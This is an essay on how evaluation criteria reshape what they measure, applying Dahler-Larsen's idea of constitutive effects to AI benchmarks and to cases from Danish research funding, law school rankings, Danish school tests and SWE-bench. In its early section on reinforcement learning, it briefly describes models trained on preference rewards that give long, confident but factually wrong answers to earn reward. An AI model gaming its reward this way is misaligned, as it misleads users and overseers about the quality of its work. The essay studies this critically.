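# Constitutive effects of evaluation criteria: how AI benchmarks reshape the systems they measure, and how the criteria could be renegotiated

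## What it means for an evaluation to shape what it measures

To evaluate something is to judge how good it is against some criterion. Schools test pupils, hospitals report waiting times, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish test scores for their models. Peter Dahler-Larsen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argues that evaluations seldom just describe what they measure, although people usually treat the results as descriptions. Once people know the criterion and have reasons to care about the result, they change what they do, and in time they may change what they mean by "good". He calls these changes constitutive effects, because the evaluation helps to constitute, or make up, the thing it is meant to describe. For AI, this raises the practical question of whether aiming at a test changes only the score, the system as well, or even the meaning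 of the quality being tested.

### How a benchmark enters the making of a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, includes in its definition that a community of researchers has typically chosen the test data and metric as its shared framework for comparison.

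A benchmark can affect a language model before the model is finished, starting with the training data. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. That collection may include public test questions along with their answers, a problem called contamination. *AI as a Sport* (2024), a history of benchmarking by Will Orr and Edward Kang, describes a dataset commonly used for training that contained examples from GLUE, a test of English understanding. Contamination can happen by accident, but developers can also collect or write practice material that resembles a test, which makes the benchmark a training target.

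Evaluation can shape a model more directly through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the procedure resembles the benchmark's scoring rule, the model is in effect practising for the benchmark. For tasks without an automatic check, developers often train a second model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, describes a familiar result in which the model gives long, confident-sounding answers that earn a high reward but get the facts wrong.

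Developers also use benchmarks to choose among versions of a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks assembled for developing the open language model of that name. The developers used an easier part of the suite for decisions about small models and the main part for decisions about the final training run. A benchmark used as a selection target can mislead even if no test question enters the training data. If a team trains fifty versions of equal ability, their scores on any one test will scatter by chance, so a team that keeps the top scorer will report a number above the ability that all fifty share. The technical guide calls this adaptive overfitting, because information about the test leaks into the model through the developers' decisions.

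How much this matters varies. Olmo 3's developers kept four benchmarks out of their decisions as a check. They had done something similar with the previous model, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the tests they watched during development largely carried over to tests they had not watched. That is one team's result on its own model, but it shows that using benchmarks to guide development can produce gains that extend beyond those benchmarks. The same team asked other developers to declare which tests they monitor during development. Without such a declaration, an outsider cannot tell whether a score comes from an unseen test or from one that has guided the work for months.

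When developers announce a model, they choose which benchmark results to feature. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses those choices to identify the most influential benchmarks. It takes its list from the headline tables of five recent release reports, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the reasoning that developers fill these tables with what they regard as the main evidence of capability. The choice can be narrow. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) traces a sample of 56 benchmarks through eleven commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. At least eight releases cited MMLU or its harder variant. Three cited BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and in two of those it was the only measure of bias.

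Buyers are the last step, and there is less evidence about them. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of what benchmarks are worth to practitioners, coded 76 remarks about problems with existing benchmarks and only 14 about areas that had enough of them. These counts suggest that practitioners read benchmarks warily, but they don't measure how often a score decides a purchase. If scores decide even some purchases, developers have a commercial reason to care about them, and that pressure affects every earlier step.

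### From unintended consequences to constitutive effects

Dahler-Larsen, who developed his argument about schools, hospitals and universities, uses the term "quality inscription" for any form in which people document quality. His examples in *Quality* (2019) range from metrics and rankings to reviews and smileys, and a place on an AI leaderboard would also qualify. In an earlier memorandum on Danish public services, *Konsekvenser af indikatorer* ("Consequences of Indicators", 2008), he points out that a number becomes an indicator only when people take it as a description of something, judge by it, and intend to act on the judgement.

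In *The Evaluation Society* (2015), Dahler-Larsen draws on Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, to separate two acts involved in measuring. To count anything, someone must decide on categories, and this already presents reality in a particular way. People then act on the figures, and their actions can make the categories more real. Once a hospital records the minutes between a patient's arrival and the first contact with staff, managers can discuss that interval, budget for it and shorten it.

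English hospitals shortened their measured waiting times, but some emergency departments did so by hiring nurses to greet new arrivals, which ended the recorded wait without treating anybody. Dahler-Larsen thinks it assumes too much to call such an episode an unintended consequence, as if the designers wanted faster care, chose an imperfect indicator, and could repair the damage with a better one. He mainly asks whose intentions should count. The people who set up a measure may never have stated their aims, and official declarations are poor evidence of them. Ministers, managers and professionals want different things, and they find new uses for a measure after it exists. Large systems of indicators may have no single designer at all. A critic who calls an effect unintended therefore implicitly sides with an imagined rational designer, and Dahler-Larsen sees no reason for research to take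 that side over any other.

Dahler-Larsen gives the example of publishing schools' average grades without adjusting for pupils' family background. A statistician will object that the figures are a poor measure of teaching quality, and may call the social sorting that follows an unintended effect. But the unadjusted figures are more useful to well-off parents, because they show where the high-achieving children go. Dahler-Larsen argues that nobody can readily establish whether the sorting was intended, and that the figures have their effect either way.

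He also objects on grounds of validity, because saying that a measure has misfired requires a standard of quality independent of the measure. His article *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators* (2014) separates trivial from advanced measure fixation, a distinction already present in the 2008 memorandum. In the trivial form, people chase the number and neglect the work, and an observer can still see the difference. In the advanced form, the number becomes the definition of quality. If a municipality defines school quality as a high score on certain tests, a teacher will struggle to argue that the tests measure it badly.

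So he drops the comparison with intentions and asks what the evaluation has helped to bring about. In *Ingen kan sige sig fri* ("No One Is Exempt", 2022), he remarks that nobody makes a new theory by putting "un-" in front of an old one. His approach was already in place in *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicator Systems* (2007). *Constitutive effects as a social accomplishment* (2012) later applied it in a case study of how the national test for immigrants influenced practices at a Danish language school.

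The argument is more persuasive for large public systems than for a single test with a named author. Dahler-Larsen grants that some effects are plainly unintended, and AI benchmark makers usually publish a paper stating what their test should measure, so their intentions, at least, are on record. But the developers who train towards the test, the marketing departments that quote its scores and the customers who read them have their own purposes. The broader term "constitutive effects" lets an investigator describe what changed before arguing about who is to blame.

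### Where the effects appear

Dahler-Larsen's 2015 essay lists five domains in which to look for constitutive effects. The other two accounts, from 2008 and 2022, list all of them except sources of knowledge.

The most familiar domain is the content of the work. Teachers whose pupils face a test rearrange lessons, topics and materials around it. Dahler-Larsen also retells a story from communist Poland, where the authorities judged furniture makers by the tons they produced, so Polish furniture became the heaviest in the world.

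Evaluation also affects timing. One Danish hospital department had to send each patient's family doctor a summary within three days of an examination. Some blood tests took the laboratory longer than that, so the department sent two letters, an empty one to meet the deadline and a proper one when the results arrived. Dahler-Larsen suggests that time is an especially common measure because, unlike quality, it is easy to count.

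Evaluation also changes people's roles and relations. When a school asks its students how satisfied they are with the teaching, it invites them to think as consumers and gives teachers a reason to compare their popularity. Orr and Kang, who treat benchmarking as a sport, argue that something similar has happened among AI researchers. By December 2023, one contest on the data science platform Kaggle, to detect essays written by language models, had drawn 2,789 people competing for more than $110,000 in prizes.

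Together, these changes can form a world view. Dahler-Larsen reads PISA, the international programme that compares the performance of 15-year-olds, as resting on the premise that education is a competition between countries, which makes sense only if all countries have the same educational goals. Nobody has to argue for this premise, because readers already accept it when they ask whether Denmark has moved up or down.

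Evaluation can also affect the remaining domain, sources of knowledge, by changing what a piece of evidence means. Dahler-Larsen cites research by Graham Vulliamy and Rosemary Webb on the number of pupils schools exclude. Once officials judge schools by that number, it also reflects how schools, parents and authorities respond to the judgement.

In practice the domains overlap. In Danish home care for the elderly, a rule about time also changed the content of the care and the relations around it. The monitoring system, Fælles Sprog ("Common Language"), allotted units of time to coded care needs. According to a study that Dahler-Larsen summarises, the tight timekeeping made it harder to vary the help from one visit to the next and took control away from both the care workers and the people they looked after.

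### Goodhart's law and a stronger claim

Discussions of AI benchmarks usually explain such problems with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern stated the familiar general version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this directly to benchmarks. A benchmark is valid only while performance on it correlates with the underlying ability, and training on its items, selective reporting and tuning to its raters' tastes each weaken that correlation.

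One can think of a score as the sum of two parts: the ability being tested and everything else that helps on that test, such as remembered answers, familiarity with the format, or a style the graders like. As long as nobody targets the test, the second part stays small or roughly equal across models. Once developers try to push the score up, they raise whichever part is easier to raise. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares the result with long-known problems in human testing, such as coaching and leaked test items, and warns that a targeted benchmark may end up measuring familiarity with its own structure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes, in economic terms, that validity behaves like a stock that runs down and should not be treated as a permanent property of the test.

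Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops tracking a quality, but it assumes that the quality itself stays the same. In *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), Theodore Kalaitzidis of Brown University makes the stronger claim that evaluation can change the quality.

Kalaitzidis starts by observing that every benchmark contains a theory of what it measures. Whoever builds a test of reasoning must decide what counts as evidence of reasoning and what would reveal its absence. Readers then assume that success on the test carries over to the ability in general, which Kalaitzidis calls the transferability assumption. Because of this assumption, developers earn recognition for the test's version of the ability, so they optimise for it. They favour system designs that do well on the test and lose interest in designs whose strengths it doesn't measure. Eventually the field understands the ability in the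 test's terms, and the test appears valid because it matches a concept it helped to form. Kalaitzidis calls this the circularity problem and distinguishes it from contamination, which is a leak of test items, and from Goodhart's law, which assumes a fixed target. The resulting concept is a "lossy compression" of the original, without the parts that were hard to test.

Kalaitzidis takes as his example a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns autonomously, from its own interaction with the world and without engineers running the training. They suggest measuring success by how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and by how many hours of exposure it needs to acquire language at a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match the human figures through brute-force statistical fitting and still count as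 a success on these measures. A defender might reply that a system that learns as fast as a child, from as little exposure, is learning autonomously however it works inside. The disagreement is about whether an ability consists in what a system does or in how it does it, which benchmark data alone cannot settle.

This case is limited evidence because it concerns the criteria in one proposal. It shows how a concept could shrink, but doesn't document that a research community now uses the smaller concept. Orr and Kang's history comes closer to showing the process. In the early 1960s two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters for testing programs that read handwriting. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman mailed them at cost, with a warning that the data made an "incomplete,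 yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Researchers still adopted the set as their common standard, and the warning was gradually forgotten. Orr and Kang think the pattern has held ever since, so that it is almost impossible to conceive of a recognised machine learning task apart from the benchmarks that define it. Their history is strongest in documenting how researchers adopted the standard and forgot its limits. It is harder to tell whether engineers in the 1960s also came to mean something narrower by "reading handwriting".

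### How broad is too broad?

Dahler-Larsen's reservations about his own concept bear directly on how to use it for AI. In the 2022 article, he concedes that his domains are so wide that they exclude almost nothing. An investigator who looks for a constitutive effect will probably find one, and can hardly ever conclude that an evaluation had none. He describes the term as a sensitizing concept, which researchers use to decide where to look, but they must specify in each study what they found.

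Not every evaluation has much effect. He supposes that many indicators are forgotten before they make any difference. An organisation may keep a measure away from its daily work, produce the figures for show while carrying on as before, accept only the uses it finds tolerable, or let the measure dominate its work. Its response depends on the rewards and sanctions attached to the measure, the strength of the professional culture, and whether the figures are public. He therefore doubts that there are universal laws about the effects of indicators.

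He also insists that the effects are not bad by definition. Research on Dutch hospitals found that staff bent their records to benefit patients, for instance to allow further examinations when a diagnosis was uncertain. The handwriting data from Bell Labs had a useful effect too. Bledsoe, a researcher, developed his program on characters from 40 of the writers and kept those from the other ten for testing. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data, now standard practice throughout machine learning. The shared dataset also exposed weak results, as when a method with a reported accuracy of 78.4 per cent scored 19.6 per cent on it.

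### Three kinds of change, and how to tell them apart

Reporting a constitutive effect is not very informative if almost anything can count as one. The concept becomes testable only when it is divided into narrower claims that could each turn out false. For AI benchmarks, three such claims are enough: score inflation, system change and redefinition.

Score inflation occurs when a score rises but the ability it is meant to measure does not. Suppose a new version of a model scores 80 per cent on a coding test where the old version scored 60. Inflation can be checked by giving both versions new tasks of the same kind, written after training ended. If the new version still leads by about twenty points, the gain was real, at least for that kind of task. If it leads by one point, nearly all of the gain was inflation. Both versions have to take the new test because a drop in one model's score might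 only mean that the new tasks are harder. The Olmo team's comparison of watched and unwatched benchmarks uses similar logic, and most of the gain remained in that case.

System change means that a model becomes different because developers trained or selected it towards the criterion. Memorising test answers also changes a model, so the term is useful only for differences that appear outside the test. The change may be an improvement in the ability the test was meant to measure, or a side effect, such as the long, confident answers that training on human preferences can produce. A difference between two versions of a model is not enough evidence, because developers alter many things at once. Training records or the developers' own account must also show that they aimed at the criterion. An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could train two copies of a model, add tasks modelled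 on the benchmark for only one, and compare how the two behave outside the benchmark.

Redefinition means that people come to understand the quality itself as whatever the test rewards. This is Dahler-Larsen's advanced fixation and the endpoint of Kalaitzidis's circle. It happens to people and institutions, so the evidence is in what they write and decide, and no measurement of the model can detect it. Dahler-Larsen's 2008 memorandum gives a rough scale of depth, from changes in how people talk, through official decisions, to changes in institutions. An engineer who says "better at coding" and means a higher score on one test shows a shallow redefinition. A company that abandons a useful feature because no benchmark measures it shows a deeper one, and a regulator that writes a particular score into its rules shows a deeper one still. The most revealing evidence comes from conflicts, such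 as whether developers doubt the test or the users when users complain about a model that scores well.

Much apparent evidence of redefinition is ambiguous. The developers who reported only BBQ results for bias in their releases may have come to equate bias with a BBQ score, or they may have used BBQ because it was available. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing the developers' reasoning.

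The three changes can occur together, and redefinition can hide inflation. Inflation is a gap between score and ability, so detecting it requires a concept of the ability that does not come from the test. If "good at coding" has come to mean a high score, no gap between the two can be found. Redefinition is unlikely ever to be complete, though, because independent concepts of an ability can survive in other fields. Kalaitzidis can argue that AI research has a shrunken concept of learning only because richer ones survive in psychology and cybernetics.

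### Renewal and renegotiation

One remedy is renewal, which replaces a test's questions but keeps its criteria for good performance. The usual technical advice, to keep a test set private and add new examples regularly, is a form of renewal. It is a sensible response to contamination and can expose scores inflated by memorized questions, but it doesn't change what the scoring rule rewards or ignores.

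In a renegotiation, the people affected reconsider what should count as good and how to score it. For the Danish department with its two letters, renewal would mean checking a different month's letters against the three-day deadline, and the department would pass again by sending empty envelopes. To renegotiate, the hospital would have to ask family doctors, patients and laboratory staff what the letter is for. They might decide to count the days from when the last result arrives, or to stop counting days and ask doctors whether the letters help them.

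Some revisions fall between replacing questions and reopening all the criteria. Experts who find that a test accepts wrong answers may rewrite its scoring rule among themselves. This changes more than the questions, but the people affected have had no part in it, and the experts may be refining an idea of quality that those people would reject. Reopening all the criteria can also undermine an evaluation. In Dahler-Larsen's view, an evaluation works only while it is less disputed than the thing it evaluates, a condition he calls the contestability differential. If a benchmark's criteria are always open to dispute, it may no longer show which model is better.

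## Research points, school tests and law school rankings

In 2009 Denmark began counting its university researchers' publications, and from 2010 the government used the count to distribute part of the universities' core funding. The system, called the bibliometric research indicator (BFI in Danish), ran for about twelve years, long enough for several groups of researchers to study its effects on universities.

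In 2005 the government originally proposed that an independent international panel assess each university's teaching, research and public communication, and that funding depend on the results. Almost four years of argument followed, because nobody could agree on how to measure most of this. The politicians then adopted a compromise drafted by the universities. It kept the older measures of student activity, outside grants and doctoral degrees, and added a publication count modelled on Norway's.

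### How a publication earned points

*Quantitative quality* (Deutz, Drachen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the count worked. Sixty-seven committees of professors maintained two lists, which by 2019 held 20,433 journals and 1,163 publishers. A publication counted only if it had passed peer review and appeared in a listed journal or with a listed publisher. Its points depended on its type and on the level the committee had assigned to the outlet.

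| Publication (2019 rules) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in a journal or series | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Chapter in a collection from a listed publisher | 0.5 | 2 | – |
| Book from a listed publisher | 5 | 8 | – |

In the preface to *En fremmed kommer til byen* ("A Stranger Comes to Town"), a study of the indicator's first ten years, Mouritzen, Opstrup and Pedersen (2018) calculate how many points their own book will earn. A level 1 book earns five points, plus 25 per cent because they came from two institutions. The total is 6.25, or just over two points each. They reckon they could have earned twice as many by splitting the book into chapters and being creative about co-authors.

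The upper level was meant to discourage that sort of calculation. Dahler-Larsen says the designers knew of an Australian study in which researchers paid per publication had produced more papers, but of poorer quality. The committees therefore chose a top group of outlets, which he puts at the best 20 per cent, and a paper there earned three times as much as an ordinary one. A third level was added in 2018, but only about one journal in a thousand reached it.

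Universities received money for their points two years later. The pool for each year was fixed, so a university gained only by improving faster than the others. Money moved only within each main area of research, so medicine could not lose funds to the humanities, and a point was worth different amounts in different fields. According to Deutz and colleagues, the average value of a point rose from about €200 in 2010 to about €2,000 in 2014. By 2018 the indicator determined about 6 per cent of core funding, up from 1 per cent at the start.

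Little of this money moved between universities, since most of it would have gone to the same ones under the old formula. In *Fastfrosset indikator* ("Frozen Indicator"), Dalland (2023) interviews Jesper Schneider, an Aarhus professor who advised the ministry when it was choosing an indicator. Schneider recalls a small shift in funding from the large universities to the small ones.

### What happened to Danish research

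Nationally, the indicator achieved little of what its supporters had hoped for. Between 2009 and 2015 the number of points rose by 39 per cent, but the number of full-time research posts rose by 45 per cent, so points per post fell slightly. The share of publications at level 2 did not change.

When a member of parliament asked about these results in 2018, Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, the ministry responsible for universities, replied that the book was more nuanced than the press release about it. The ministry added that productivity might have fallen further without the indicator. National totals cannot rule this out, because there is no comparable case of Denmark without the indicator. Schneider and Norn report in *The citation impact of Danish research* that the impact of Danish research, measured by citations relative to other countries, has declined continuously since 2010.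 The timing suggests that the indicator may have contributed, but so may many other things that happened to Danish universities in those years.

Deutz and colleagues analysed each field separately, using registry data up to 2019, and found more change. Researchers in the natural sciences and technology published more in the higher-level journals. Social scientists shifted towards journal articles, and humanities scholars towards chapters in collections. Health researchers did not noticeably change. These results partly conflict with the flat level 2 share that Mouritzen and colleagues found, though the two studies cover different years, and a national average can hide changes within fields. Neither study had a control group, but the field differences fit an explanation both offer, that medical researchers had been chasing citations and prestigious journals for years and had little reason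 to notice one more measure, while counting was new in the humanities.

### Managers who turned the volume up or down

The effects were clearest at the department level. Mouritzen and colleagues surveyed researchers at 66 departments, a third of the country's total, in 2011 and again in 2015. They built a scale of implementation from 0 to 100, based on questions about what researchers knew of the indicator and how they used it. The average was only 27 in both years, and a fifth of the researchers in 2015 had never heard of the indicator.

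In one humanities department at Aalborg University, 77 per cent of respondents knew how many points they had earned the year before. At the other extreme, in one department at the Technical University of Denmark, no respondents knew, and 41 per cent did not know that the indicator existed. These were small groups, of 22 and 28 people. Both universities were under the same national rules, but the Technical University's leaders had told staff that points should play no part in decisions about research, while Aalborg's had embraced and amplified the system. In 2014 a point in social science was worth about 8,000 kroner in the national formula. Aalborg gave the faculty more than 58,000 kroner for each point, whatever the field.

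Some managers also applied the indicator to individuals. Two universities set a minimum number of points that each researcher should earn in a year, and some libraries drew up lists of people's scores before a round of redundancies.

Where managers applied the indicator more directly to individual researchers, productivity tended to grow, but mainly in level 1 outlets, so the share of work at level 2 fell. People in these departments also reported a worse working environment, more scheming for points, more weight on quantity and less on long-term research. Departments whose managers embraced the indicator may already have differed from the rest, so the indicator may not have caused all of this. Still, the pattern fits the points table, in which three ordinary articles earn as many points as one in a leading journal and are usually easier to get accepted.

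Managers used the indicator most in the humanities, even though researchers there had been the most hostile to it. A likely reason is that mergers had left heads of department in charge of people they hardly knew. At Aarhus, 26 humanities departments had become four, and drama, once a department of twelve academics, was now part of one with more than 300. Humanities heads also lacked the citation statistics that heads in medicine had, so the points gave them a quick way to see who was producing what.

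Lind (2019), in *The missing link*, examined how managers at two Danish universities adapted the indicator to local use. Researchers usually classify such systems as strong or weak by design, but Lind found that their strength also depends to some extent on managers, whose freedom was limited by money, local culture, competing indicators and the problems they thought they had to solve. This matters for deciding who is responsible for the indicator's effects. Dahler-Larsen recalls a ministry representative who, on hearing that universities were applying the counts to individuals, answered that this had never been the intention. He thinks that excuse is no longer acceptable. He is equally critical of his own profession, since senior researchers who tell young colleagues that only certain journals count may be describing a stricter system than their department actually has.

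### Peer review after the points

Dahler-Larsen observes that the indicator counted only peer-reviewed work, so it still depended on reviewers' opinions. Its advocates had liked counting because it seemed objective, and they meant it to improve on those opinions.

The points system also gave people a new reason to want the "peer reviewed" label. Dahler-Larsen describes how editors began sending him letters inviting him to write a chapter. They promised that it would be peer reviewed and would earn points, and added that with his experience he need hardly fear rejection. Peer review has traditionally served both to help authors improve their work and to decide whether it is good enough to publish. In cases like these it no longer serves the second purpose, because the editor has effectively accepted the chapter before it is written. Readers therefore learn less from the label than they used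 to. The points system thus redefined peer review, a related practice that nobody had set out to measure.

We can't tell from a professor's correspondence how common this was. Checks of the publications that universities registered offer some indirect support. Two checks, of publications collected in 2010 and 2013, found problems with the quality of the data, and Schneider and Pedersen (2016) followed them up. Mouritzen and colleagues call the problems fairly alarming. But a publication can be registered wrongly because someone misread the rules, which is different from its review having become meaningless.

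Dahler-Larsen also once asked one of the indicator's architects what would stop him from collecting points by publishing many second-rate papers. The architect replied that nothing would, except that Dahler-Larsen would surely care what his colleagues thought of him. The designers were relying on a professional conscience that the points did not reward, and Dahler-Larsen worries that this conscience may change once the points are in place.

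Researchers were involved in the indicator from the start. *Making Lists, Enlisting Scientists* (2011) describes how making the journal lists both gave academics a say in the indicator and recruited them for research policy. Poul Erik Mouritzen, who co-wrote the ten-year study, had sat on the indicator's academic committee since 2007. He and his co-authors abandoned an early book for fear of influencing the people they were studying. But when they found the faulty registrations, they felt obliged to publish at once, and they admit that they therefore ended up studying phenomena they had helped to create.

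### An indicator abolished, and its last results kept

The indicator closed on 3 December 2021, after a new political agreement on research funding. *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University* (Bennike and Melchiorsen, 2022) reports that the ministry had awarded points for the last time that June. The official reason for the closure was that the system cost too much to administer. In Dalland's interview, Schneider doubts that this was the only reason. He thinks that people who disliked the indicator persuaded some politicians, and that it was hard to defend because nobody had ever been clear about its purpose. He also thinks it had stopped motivating people, since they soon learn to aim at an indicator in ways that weaken its effect.

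Ending the count did not reopen the question of what good research is. The government kept distributing the money according to the 2020 results, so universities could no longer increase their share by publishing more. This arrangement was due to last until 2024, and in mid-2023 Schneider knew of no plan for what should replace it.

Aalborg, which had relied on the indicator most heavily, decided to build its own. A committee with members from the four faculties, the finance department and the library began work in September 2022 and planned to consult the university's academic councils. The university's board wanted a measure that would show the diversity of research as well as its excellence and allow for differences between disciplines. The resulting indicator, which Stoustrup, Jensen and colleagues (2023) present in *AAU Forsknings og Innovationsindikator*, is meant to promote collaboration,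 visibility and openness alongside publishing. This comes closer to a renegotiation than anything the state did, but it took place inside one university, and the board had already decided that there would be an indicator.

### Why law schools obeyed a magazine

American law schools reorganised themselves around the annual ranking by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, even though no American government pays them according to their place in it. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder set out to explain why in *Rankings and reactivity* (2007), a study based largely on interviews with law school administrators and teachers. At the time, 40 per cent of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Another 25 per cent came from its selectivity, measured mainly by its students' grades and law school admission test scores. The rest came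 from the school's resources and its graduates' success in finding jobs.

Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms. The first is commensuration, the conversion of unlike qualities into a single scale. A school that teaches working adults in the evening and a school that trains future professors do different jobs, but a ranking places one above the other. The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy, through which a small difference between two schools, perhaps only noise, can grow into a real one. Good applicants prefer highly ranked schools, and their test scores then help keep those schools high. The academics who fill in the reputation survey know little about most of the schools on it, so they may rely on what they remember of last year's ranking. University leaders may also give more money to a law school that is rising in the rankings.

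The interviews showed that schools responded by moving scholarship money towards applicants with high test marks, which changed who could afford to attend. They also spent heavily on brochures for the people who would fill in the survey. Some placed students with weaker marks in part-time programmes, which the formula left out at the time. This raised their scores without changing the teaching.

For the schools at the very top, it is hard to dismiss the possibility that rankings mostly reflect existing differences, because Yale and Harvard were famous long before anyone ranked them. The case for a self-fulfilling prophecy is stronger in the middle of the list, where scores are close together and a school can drop several places for trivial reasons. If applicants react to such a drop, they are reacting to the ranking itself. An earlier statistical study by Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found that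 applicants did respond to changes in rank.

People can take part in a constitutive effect without believing in the measure. Dahler-Larsen attributes the law school ranking's power to the alliances around it, between journalists, funders, board members, and former and future students. A dean who thinks the criteria are unfair still has to answer to all of them. Dahler-Larsen found the same dilemma among Danish upper-secondary teachers, who distrusted student satisfaction scores as a measure of quality but could not resist advertising their good scores when falling enrolment put two of their jobs at risk.

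### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had long held first place, announced it would stop supplying data for the ranking. Harvard did the same that day, and dozens of other schools followed over the next few months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula counted graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships almost as if they were unemployed, and that it rewarded schools for giving scholarship money to students with high test marks rather than students in need.

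The boycott could not take a school off the list, because *U.S. News* went on ranking every school from public data, but it did lead the publisher to talk with deans. After those talks, *U.S. News* gave the fellowships full credit and dropped spending per student from the formula. In the ranking of May 2023, reputation fell from 40 to 25 per cent of the score, and the weight of admissions marks fell by roughly half. Employment and success in the bar examination, which lawyers must pass to practise, made up 58 per cent, more than twice their earlier share.

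These changes go beyond correcting errors because they redefine a good law school, putting more emphasis on whether graduates qualify and find work and less on whether the school attracts strong students. They also resolved one of Yale's complaints and weakened another. The top of the ranking barely changed, with Yale first again, now tied with Stanford. Many schools lower down changed places, but new weights produce such shifts automatically, so they are not evidence that any school had begun to teach differently. Finding that out would require tracking scholarships, admissions and job placements over several years. The old temptations also remain, since a school can raise its bar results by turning away applicants who look likely to fail instead of by teaching better.

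The renegotiation was lopsided because the schools with the power to force it needed the ranking least, and the publisher kept the final decision.

### The Danish school tests

Denmark's national tests, compulsory in its public schools from 2010, were computer-based and adaptive, with the program choosing each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. The program also marked the tests, which limited what they could include. Dahler-Larsen notes that they covered reading but not writing, which a computer could not easily mark. He asks how this affects the way teachers and pupils approach Danish, and which politician would accept being allowed to use the language only for reading.

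In his 2008 memorandum, Dahler-Larsen warned that politicians or journalists may later attach a standard for a good result to an indicator whose makers set none. This is roughly what happened in the 2014 school reform, which set the goal that at least 80 per cent of pupils should be good at reading and arithmetic, as measured by the national tests. The goal made a test score part of the official meaning of a successful school system.

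In 2019 Jeppe Bundsgaard and Svend Kreiner reported serious faults in how the tests measured pupils' ability. A wide public debate and a thorough evaluation followed, and an advisory group with many stakeholders discussed what future tests might look like. In 2021 the political parties behind the school legislation agreed to replace the system. Dahler-Larsen, writing in January 2022, wonders whether this process could serve as a model, or at least a pilot, for dealing with constitutive effects democratically. He wants a way to inform decision-makers of such effects, so that they deal with them instead of dismissing them as unintended. He also cautions against relying on this approach alone.

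The process did well by that standard, since the criticism came from outside the ministry, reached the politicians and led them to act. As a renegotiation, which is a stricter standard, the result is more mixed. Dahler-Larsen says the advisory group was asked to suggest what tests could look like if the country wished to keep national tests. The political parties were left to decide whether to keep them, and they did. The new tests replace the adaptive method with a fixed set of questions, which addresses much of the technical criticism. They still concentrate on reading and mathematics, so his question about writing still applies.

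It is also too early to judge how the reform has affected classrooms. Schools used transitional tests for some years, and the new ones were planned for the school year 2026/27. Much will depend on what schools do with the results. In *Reflections on vocabularies in research on evaluation*, Dahler-Larsen (2016) comments on a group of studies of Swedish schools. He argues that teachers and head teachers help keep evaluation going by producing the data and passing it on, and so should not be seen as victims of evaluations imposed from the capital. Parents who use the data to choose schools are also the voters who elected the policymakers. He regretted that the studies had little on how evaluation affects pupils' daily lives, since he thought pupils of thirteen to fifteen were old enough to be asked.

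## SWE-bench and its replacements: tests of AI coding

Denmark's national tests left out writing because a computer could not easily mark it. Programming looks easier for a computer to test, since the computer can run a program and check what it does. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks released in 2023, relies on such checks. A later version became a standard way to show that a model was good at coding, but OpenAI has since abandoned that version and no longer recommends its successor.

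### How a task works, and how one went wrong

Programmers develop much open-source software in public on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault describes it in a post called an issue. Somebody proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. A pull request often includes tests, short programs that run the changed code and check the results.

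SWE-bench consists of 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, all of which programmers had already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. A grading program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, to check that the fix broke nothing else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if they all pass.

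One task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable should hold. If the code declared `a` as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The maintainers' repair included a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The user's report doesn't mention this name, and a programmer could repair the diagrams without any such function. But the test file begins by importing `get_annotation`. If a model's repair doesn't define a function with that name, Python stops with an error before checking any diagrams, and the repair scores zero even if it is correct.

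These tests were fine when the maintainers wrote them, because they only had to check one repair, whose function names the maintainers knew. They became unfair when the benchmark used them to judge solutions by someone who had never seen that repair.

Other tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. In sympy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three faults in the same function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often fix the described fault and still fail.

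### The Verified set and its audit

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Experts reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three experts on each, and kept 500, which OpenAI published that August as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 93 reviewers in its reference entry *SWE-bench Verified*. The pylint and sympy tasks both passed the review.

Developers began quoting Verified scores in their release announcements, and OpenAI used the benchmark to track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the risks of new models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

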